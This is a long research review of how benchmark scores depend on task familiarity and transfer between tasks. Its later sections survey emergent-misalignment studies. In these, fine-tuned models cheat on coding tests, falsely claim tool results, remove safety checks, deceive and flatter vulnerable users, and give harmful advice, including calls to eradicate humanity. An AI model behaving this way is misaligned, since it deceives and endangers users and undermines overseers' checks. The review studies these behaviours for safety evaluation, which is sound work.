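Researchers have not settled on an explanation. One possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to the prompt's layout. The untrained model did much better without the standard chat template, and training with the template largely raised its score to that level. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports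 that on LiveMathBench, a newer test, the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which also suggests that it was adjusting to the format.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens, the word fragments that language models read. They kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, accuracy on real maths problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no problems to learn from in either case, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

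Random-reward training on the same prompts could serve as a control in a transfer matrix. But Mao and colleagues' runs varied so widely that each source task would need many training runs.

### Transfer without training

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BENTO*, avoid the cost of training by estimating transfer from examples in the prompt. They show a model an instruction and several solved examples from task A, followed by a question from task B, and record how often it answers B correctly. After doing this for every pair of tasks, they subtract the average of each column, which removes the effect that any examples would have on that target. They then compare whole rows. If Aₖ and Bₖ are the adjusted scores on target k after examples from A and B, the distance between A and B is

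√(Σₖ (Aₖ − Bₖ)²)

Two tasks are close if their examples help and hinder the same targets.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects. The resulting groups were mostly sensible, with all three history subjects together, but professional law ended up with biology. They take this as a sign that the tasks are connected in a less obvious way. Every MMLU question has four options, so the answer format cannot explain the grouping, but question length might. The researchers say that similar formats, related topics and useful knowledge can all raise their measure.

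They used the distances to choose a few subjects to represent the whole benchmark. Three subjects chosen this way predicted the overall scores of nine models with an error of about 3%, compared with 14% for three random subjects. But with eight subjects, the same version of the method had an error of 17%, compared with 10% for eight random subjects, so the three-subject result may be partly luck. Even a reliable prediction would show only that the chosen subjects represent the average well.

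The method also measures something narrower than transfer from training. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so they resemble Gick and Holyoak's hint more than practice. The method can show that examples from A prompt the model to use an ability that B needs, but not how strengthening that ability through training would affect performance on B.

### Constructs and format in the same matrix

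These matrices are useful for showing which benchmark scores change easily, though few of the researchers were looking for this. If a score rises after training on nearly any task, or with random rewards, it may depend heavily on format or on how readily the model uses what it already knows.

Transfer results are much less useful for identifying constructs. The sentiment datasets formed the most convincing group in Krishna and colleagues' matrix, but they lost most of their transfer to IMDB when the labels changed. Yin and colleagues' maths gains remained after a check for format, but training on every source produced them, so they could not show which tasks belong together. Failures to transfer can be more informative when the source training clearly worked. Logic training raised scores by 76.6 points on its own test and 3.4 on the puzzle test, so what the model learned was of little use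 for the other puzzles. But the model may have learned a trick for one type of puzzle without any change in its general reasoning.

Some of the necessary checks require no further training. An experimenter can compare every starting score with the score expected from guessing, count how often the model gives each answer, and test the untrained model with a few solved examples in its prompt. These checks would have exposed many of the misleading cells in the published matrices. Identifying what the remaining transfer consists of requires a matched control, such as Chang and Lu's version of HellaSwag.

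## Giving every model the same training before the test

Many of the gains in the published transfer matrices came from models learning how to answer a test. Released models already differ in task familiarity, which is how well a model's earlier training happens to have prepared it for a test's format and kind of question. These differences distort comparisons between models. One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing any of them.

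The experimenter gives many different models the same training on the target task itself, rather than on another task as in a transfer experiment, and then checks which differences between the models remain. The evidence still comes from differences among models, as in factor analysis of ordinary scores, but the training should remove unequal preparation as a cause of those differences.

### Training on the test task

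Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this problem from training on a test's own questions, which is cheating because it breaks an agreed rule. Many developers legitimately add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the pretraining text that leads to the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and they doubt that anyone can reliably detect or forbid it.

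The researchers took 56 base models, which have not been fine-tuned for chat, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. With the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

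The researchers checked the method on a case where they knew the answer by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The lead disappeared when the researchers then trained both the copies and the originals on the task data. The method can therefore remove an advantage known to come from training on the task.

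Another experiment changed only the format. MMLU questions normally come with four lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. On ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which both normally use the cloze format, newer models did no better than older ones. The newer models took a large lead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote these two tests with lettered options, and they lost their lead on MMLU when it was rewritten in the cloze format. This is good evidence that newer models scored higher on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and not because they had more knowledge.

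The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because there was no similar change of format, and 600,000 maths problems can teach a model mathematics as well as how to answer. If newer models had learned more mathematics in pretraining and older ones caught up during fine-tuning, their scores would converge in the same way. The paper compares its remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers let everyone train that way. But athletes came to value altitude training as a way to become better runners, so the comparison fits this alternative explanation just as well.

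Giving every model the same training changed which ones looked best. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, and one model moved 21 places on GSM8K.

### Do benchmarks agree after equal training?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter for each model on each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. Training lasted up to five passes through at most 50,000 examples, and they used a separate set of questions to choose the best version. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models before and after this training.

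They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two benchmarks order each pair of models. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. The benchmarks agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

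The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before training and 88% afterwards, so training halved the disagreements. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The original ranking on NQ-Open therefore probably depended heavily on how well each model's earlier training suited that test.

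Some of this improvement did not require training. When Zhang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt without training the models, average agreement rose to 0.61. That increase is more than a third of the total rise, and examples in a prompt can hardly have given the models much new ability.

The selection of benchmarks may have made the agreement look more general than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them with training. They also left out PAWS, a paraphrase test, because before training it ranked models in roughly the opposite order to nearly all the others. They attributed this to an unusual prompt, which is plausible, but PAWS could also have disagreed with the other benchmarks because it measures something different.

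### One common potential?

Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component explained 70% of the variance before training and 86% after it. Among the Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74% to 93%. They conclude that a model's potential, meaning how well it can perform after such training, depends mostly on one factor. On this view, the other factors that researchers find in ordinary scores may largely reflect which tests each developer's data happened to suit.

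Their best evidence that fine-tuning did not create this factor comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They measured it on documents written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the order largely existed beforehand. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting general text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives some independent support. It reports that pretraining computation predicts the best performance attainable after later training more consistently than it predicts base models' scores, and that progress due to computation lies mainly along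 one dimension.

A second reading is less favourable to the benchmarks. If every test ranks models in the same order, the rankings provide convergent evidence but hardly any discriminant evidence. Zhang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into six categories. Some of the average taus within and between categories were:

| Benchmarks compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
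| Language understanding with question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Question answering with each other | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Question answering with medicine | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Maths with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Maths with commonsense reasoning | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Maths with physics, biology and chemistry | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Before training, language-understanding tests agreed more with each other than with question-answering tests on how models ranked. After training they did not, so the rankings no longer separate the two categories. The evidence for a separate language-understanding category was weaker still when the researchers counted statistically insignificant differences between models as ties, because its tests then agreed less with each other (0.69) than with question-answering tests (0.77).

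The maths tests changed in the opposite direction. Before training, they agreed with each other less than with the commonsense tests, but their agreement with each other rose considerably afterwards. This looks like a real maths ability that unequal preparation had hidden, but the category contains only two tests, MathQA and GSM8K, so the figure of 0.84 describes a single pair. MathQA also agreed at 0.85 with CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

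The benchmark labels were poor guides to which tests would agree even before training, so training removed little discriminant evidence overall. Across the six categories, average agreement within a category exceeded average agreement between categories by about 0.05 before training and 0.04 after it.

### The effect of model size

This single factor may mostly reflect model size and the computation that goes with it, as Kearns suspected of the general factors in ordinary scores. The models in this study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that the first component rises with pretraining computation.

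They also calculated the average agreement among models of similar size:

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training improved agreement between benchmarks in every group, which supports the claim that unequal preparation had distorted the rankings. But among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked a pair of models in the same order only about 64% of the time.

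Results for individual model families fit the same explanation. The eight Pythia models range from the smallest in the study to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same amount of text. Agreement among them rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models all used similar amounts of computation, and agreement among them rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

However, benchmarks can rank similar models differently even when they measure the same construct, because these models are closer in ability and chance errors in their scores change the order more often. A better test would compare many models of one size, with enough questions and repeated training runs to measure small differences reliably. If maths tests still agreed with each other more than with reading tests, that would be evidence of a separate maths ability. The current results fit both a single general ability and several abilities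 that all grow with computation. Zhang also treats the nature of the factor as an open question in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*.

### Equal training can have unequal effects

Zhang describes the test after training as a question of "who learns this best". That is a different property from what a model can do when it is released, and it depends on how much training the models get. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on building a language model, separates a model's starting point from its rate of learning with the formula

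score = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

where N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the score at that point, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Suppose model X has b = 60 and k = 2, while model Y has b = 50 and k = 8. With ten times the initial data, X leads by 62 to 58. With a hundred times, Y leads by 66 to 64. Both comparisons give the two models identical training, so a ranking after "the same training" holds only for that amount of it.

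*No Second Run* also fine-tuned versions of its model saved at different points in pretraining. Rankings before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.80 among 13 earlier versions and 0.44 among 10 later ones. In the earlier group, the version that ranked sixth before fine-tuning ranked first afterwards. Some of the disagreement between rankings may be due to noise or to the use of different benchmarks before and after.

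The effect of the training can also depend on what a model has already seen. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set helped models that had seen few or no copies of the test questions in pretraining. It could make small models that had seen many copies do worse on the test, because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Losing memorised answers makes a comparison fairer, but a fixed amount of training may not remove exactly the unfair part of a model's lead.

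Fine-tuning may even erase the differences the experimenter wants to measure. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 27 versions of a tiny model with 16 million parameters. Their perplexities on held-out text ranged from 89 to 384, where lower is better. After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Five models that started from random weights, with no pretraining, scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning. The GLUE scores were therefore almost useless for judging the pretraining. This probably did not happen to most of Zhang and colleagues' larger models, whose rankings after training agreed well with perplexity. But the result is a reason to be careful when two groups of models score the same after fine-tuning, and to include a model with no pretraining as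 a check.

### Training on the test questions without the answers

Fine-tuning on task data requires suitable data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The method first trains the model on that question with reinforcement learning, which mostly teaches it the format. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without using their answers. The model generates 32 responses to each question and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer.

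They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that research groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In scores taken from earlier papers, the fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 27 points higher than the base model. After every model received the same test-time training, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned versions. Models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage. Most of the other fine-tuning methods had apparently made the base model better at using abilities it already had, while learning from a stronger model may have added new ones.

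The 27 points probably don't all come from task familiarity, since the earlier papers may have used different prompts and settings. A pair of Llama models shows how large this problem can be. The base model's reported MATH500 score was 0.6%, against 50.0% for the fine-tuned version. After test-time training, they scored 40.5% and 46.3% respectively. The 0.6% is more likely to reflect unreadable or misformatted answers than a lack of mathematical ability, but the remaining gap of nearly six points is not negligible.

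Memory could also explain some of the base model's recovery. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had apparently memorised many MATH-500 problems, and training might have helped it recall the answers. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the same model could not complete any AIME 2025 problem when given its first 60%. Wang and Heckel found a small average gap on AIME 2025 too, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

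Because the models practise on the test questions, they might also be adapting to those particular questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by training models on half of MATH500 and testing them on both halves. The models scored almost the same on each.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave much less stable results. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. With their own method, the score varied by less than one point when they changed the single labelled question. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage in stability, because changing the dataset is a much bigger change than choosing another question from the same benchmark. Still, 16 points is more than half the original gap between base and fine-tuned models, so anyone who gives all models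 "the same training" should try several datasets before trusting the result.

The single labelled question can matter a lot. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel skipped it for one small model and rewarded the model only for giving its most common answer. The model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. Rewarding agreement makes a model more consistent, but that improves its accuracy only if its most common answers tend to be right.

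### Limits, and the problem with safety tests

Of Zhang and colleagues' 24 benchmarks, 22 test which of a few fixed answers a model assigns the highest probability, and most of these are multiple-choice. The other two, NQ-Open and GSM8K, require the model to write an answer. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with how well their instruction-tuned versions answered open-ended medical questions. That study did not give the base models the same training before the knowledge tests, so its result doesn't contradict the single factor. But nobody has shown that the factor extends to long written answers, or to models with far more than 14 billion parameters.

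None of the 24 benchmarks tests safety, and the method would be hard to apply to one that does. If every model is trained on maths problems before a maths test, the test still usefully measures how good each can become. But training every model to refuse harmful requests before a refusal test could make them all refuse, and the test would then show little about which of them refused beforehand. Refusal and honesty are tendencies, and a developer who wants to release a model needs to know how it behaves without the extra training. Wang and Heckel's reward for the most common answer would be worse still, since a model that usually lied under pressure would learn to lie every time.

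An evaluator could instead equalise only the preparation unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Before an honesty test such as MASK, the evaluator could give every model the matched control training from a transfer experiment, which provides practice with the format but no reason to lie. If the honesty ranking then changed, the original scores probably depended on familiarity with the format, unless the practice itself made some models more honest.

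## Safety benchmarks when models are trained to misbehave

Researchers can train one model to misbehave in a narrow way and measure what else changes, instead of giving every model the same preparation for a safety test. Many teams have done this since 2025, mostly to understand a risk of fine-tuning rather than to validate tests. Their experiments are still designed like transfer studies, with a source task, several targets and sometimes a good control.

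### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money, and arguments for eradicating humanity. The term "emergent misalignment" now means any broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

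Betley and colleagues trained two copies of the model as controls. The copy trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so practice at coding cannot explain the effect. The other copy was trained on insecure code, but with requests that gave an educational reason for wanting it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) note in *Inoculation Prompting* that this context prevented broad misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

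The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48 others. Betley and colleagues had fixed the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards for their interesting answers, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a wider range of tests. Their results amount to one row of a transfer matrix, with a matched control. Higher scores are better throughout:

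| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein's alignment test | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Betley's 48 questions | not given | 89.9 | 83.4 |
| StrongREJECT (refusing harmful requests) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

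Training on insecure code lowered the deception score by 23 points relative to the control, but lowered refusals by only about one point, although they could have fallen much further. The model still refused almost every harmful request, but sometimes gave harmful answers to harmless ones. This is good discriminant evidence that refusal tests measure something different from the other tests.

Training on insecure code left the TruthfulQA score 12 points below the original model's and 19.5 points below the control's, because training on secure code had raised the control's score. The larger figure is the right measure of the effect only if training on insecure code gave the same gain and the flaws in the code then cancelled it.

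The effect was uneven even across the eight questions. Two of them, about what the model would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world, account for about 60% of the total difference between the insecure and secure models. On another, a message from a bored user, the models differed by less than three points.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that simply returns the answers its tests expect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to reward hack on harmless tasks, and some became broadly misaligned. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the effect was weak or absent in Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data. The model also cheated on other coding problems and gave misaligned answers to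 Betley's eight questions. Training on similar examples without the cheating did not produce misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in a company's real training environments. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) report in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that learning to cheat led the models to misbehave on both safety tests and realistic agentic tasks. They add that the study gave few details of the models and training, which makes it hard to reproduce.

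Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got a different result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They examined a GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating and an o3-mini that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Both scored 0% on the paper's main 44-question misalignment test. But compared with models trained not to cheat, both more often claimed to have results from tools they could not use, and more often removed safety checks when that helped with a task. The GPT-4o model also made up more facts about events that happened after its training data ended.

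These findings need not conflict, because the teams used different training data and counted different answers as misaligned. Wang and colleagues counted an answer only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for power alone was not enough. Tan and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 50 out of 100 for alignment, whereas the usual threshold in this field is 30.

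Someone who saw only the results from the 44 questions would have concluded that cheating at code does not transfer to misalignment. The other tests suggest that it transfers to deception, although a nuisance factor could account for part of that. A model that has learned to produce something that passes no matter what may give confident answers whether or not it has any basis for them. That habit would explain the invented results and facts, but it explains the removal of safety checks less convincingly.

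### A shared character

Training a model on flawed code can also change its answers to questions about ruling the world. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including some nasty ones. In their account, training can easily make bad code or bad advice more probable by strengthening such a character, which then influences the model's answers on every other subject.

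Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects produced the same broad effect, while training it on correct advice did not. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. The model wrote its own answers in that experiment, so it can't simply have copied a sinister tone from the training examples. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

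Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after harmful training, and strengthened each one in the original model. Strengthening a feature they call "toxic persona", which is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, made the original model give misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

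The researchers selected the features partly for their effect on misalignment scores, so it is less surprising that the strongest ones changed those scores. Cases where the score had not moved provide better evidence. The toxic persona feature was more active than normal in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat, even though that model's misalignment score was 0%. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, and the misalignment score was again 0%.

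*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides further evidence that different kinds of bad advice have something in common. Three models, each trained on one kind of bad advice (medical, financial or sports), gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. The researchers then used ten fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to measure how much training had increased each model's preference for the misaligned answer. The average increase was almost the same in all three models (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), even though the medical model had written all the answers. But this measure compares each model with itself before this training, so part of the increase could come from training on any advice, good or bad.

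If the persona account is right, scores on different safety tests can change together because they depend on the same character the model has adopted, rather than on a shared skill. Training on bad car advice might make a model more likely to recommend fraud, threaten users and praise dictators. But a developer could later add training examples about fraud that make the model recommend it less often and leave the threats unchanged.

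This resembles the problem of training that joins previously separate behaviours, except that here the behaviours were partly linked before any harmful training. Strengthening a single feature in the original GPT-4o was enough to produce several kinds of misbehaviour.

A single character does not account for all the misbehavior, though. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts, but not to more factual errors or false claims about tools. Strengthening a sarcasm feature increased factual errors, and strengthening a deception feature increased false claims about tools. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

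### Models that did not become misaligned

Only some models show emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. To test alignment, they had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and used another model to score each completion from 0 to 10. Insecure code had a significant harmful effect in both training runs on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.0 and 1.2 points). Three others showed the effect in one run, and seven showed it in neither.

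Both of the clearly affected models have more than 200 billion parameters. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between parameter count and the size of the effect was 0.67, but a few very large models account for most of it. The duration of training also mattered. On average, affected models had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill before the researchers could detect any misalignment. A smaller effect may have begun earlier, because the researchers treated a model as unharmed whenever the difference was not statistically significant.

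In these results, the transfer from insecure code to misalignment is large in one model and absent in another. Even within the same model, it can be large or absent depending on when training stops. This makes it hard to generalize about transfer between the two tasks. A team that used only an 8-billion-parameter model would probably conclude that the tasks have nothing in common.

The subject of the training made an even larger difference. Reckless medical advice lowered alignment scores in all 12 models, usually early in training. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap with their test, which includes many questions about safety and harm. If so, much of the drop is near transfer and is weaker evidence of a broad change in the model.

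After training on insecure code, alignment and truthfulness often worsened separately. Fifteen combinations of model and training run got significantly worse on the alignment test, TruthfulQA or both, but only five got worse on both. TruthfulQA scores tended to fall as the model learned the coding task (an average correlation of 0.62), while alignment scores were almost unrelated to it (0.07). If one underlying trait produced both scores, they should have fallen together more often, although random variation and differences in the tests' sensitivity could sometimes make one fall without the other.

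Incidental differences between training sets, such as answer length, can also affect these experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. After the risky advice, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to restore its good behaviour, and further risky training then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model, but the result shows that a control with good answers to the same questions is not fully matched if those answers are longer.

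Harmless training can produce similar scores. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models then gave some misaligned answers. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. A 2026 critique of misalignment research, also titled *Position*, reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. It compares these with 4.0% in another study that used deliberately bad code.

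If training on a taste for recorder solos raises the score about as much as training on security flaws, a rise does not show that the source task had anything to do with malice. A defender of the persona account could reply that strange tastes suggest a strange character. That may be true, but it weakens the inference from transfer to a shared construct.

### Do safety scores predict which models go wrong?

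If safety benchmarks measure a stable disposition, models with better scores should be harder to train into harmful behavior. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each one by reinforcement learning in three simulated settings, where the reward was an estimate of the user's satisfaction. Half the users were open to good advice, and the rest wanted something else, such as encouragement to start smoking or agreement with their political views. The researchers then measured how much more harmfully each model treated the second group than the first.

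This measures misbehaviour in the training task itself, whereas Betley and colleagues measured it elsewhere. But the models and benchmark scores came from *Safetywashing*, so the study is a direct test of whether those scores predict anything. The table shows rank correlations with harmful treatment. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behaviour, so a useful benchmark should have a negative correlation:

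| Property before training | Therapy chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| MACHIAVELLI | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models behaved better as therapy chatbots and worse in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice setting step by step. They presented the chatbot as a therapist, stated the users' vulnerability explicitly, and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. The correlation between model size and behavior then moved close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at detecting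 from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

Most of the safety benchmarks had no significant relation to the outcome. Discrim-Eval was significantly related to it in two settings, but in opposite directions. Eshuijs and colleagues regard sycophancy as the exception because it predicted behaviour well for general advice, where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

Even that exception is doubtful. The sycophancy benchmark correlated −0.67 with general capability in *Safetywashing*, and in all three settings capability was more strongly related to harmful treatment than sycophancy was. The benchmark may have worked for general advice only because more capable models both score worse on it and exploit users more. With 11 models, it is hardly possible to tell whether sycophancy or capability explains the result.

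The models' starting behaviour did not predict how harmful they would become either. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated the two groups the same at the start of training for the therapy setting, but the smallest ended up among the worst. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training also became much more harmful than chat models of the same size. Safety training had evidently made some difference that did not show up in the benchmarks or the first responses.

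### The same behaviour under another instruction

Betley's educational control suggests that the reason for a bad answer affects how far the behaviour spreads. Two teams turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. The trainer leaves the bad answers unchanged, adds an instruction to behave badly, and later tests the model without it.

Tan and colleagues first tested harmless traits, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

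They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. When tested without it, the models still wrote insecure code, cheated on simple tasks and expressed odd preferences, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions than models trained without the instruction. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%. A placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help, so the instruction's meaning matters.

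In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on code that passed a visible test but did not work in general. When the training prompts asked for exactly that kind of code, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than it did after ordinary training. This differs from Tan's result because the trained behaviour itself became less common. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, worked much worse. The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In training on sycophantic answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

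Wichers and colleagues tested only training by imitation. Eshuijs and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's team also used inoculation successfully against the effects of reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. If so, the loss of transfer is not evidence against a shared factor, because the training hardly changed that factor. A large transfer from insecure code would then reflect both what the two tasks have in common and the lack of an innocent explanation in the training prompts.

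Alternatively, the misbehaviour may have spread just as far but appear only in response to certain cues. The model from the educational control behaved well by default. When Tan and colleagues told it that they were teaching a class on cybersecurity, it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas the original model gave none under the same prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt. To measure how far a behaviour has spread, experimenters should therefore test the model both with and without its training context.

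### What a misalignment score combines

"Misalignment" seems to be a composite rather than a single attribute. Deception can rise while the misalignment score stays at zero, truthfulness can fall without a fall in alignment, and refusals may hardly change. The score is still useful as a warning, since training on good answers to the same questions rarely raises it, but it does not identify what has gone wrong.

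Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, propose replacing the score with a profile of eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items. They leave out any that share a subject with the training data. For example, requests for malware do not count when the model was trained on insecure code. They also track refusal, coherence and general ability, because changes in these could be mistaken for changes in alignment.

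One study trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. Two such models would look equally dangerous on Betley's eight questions, even if one mainly deceived users and the other mainly insulted them.

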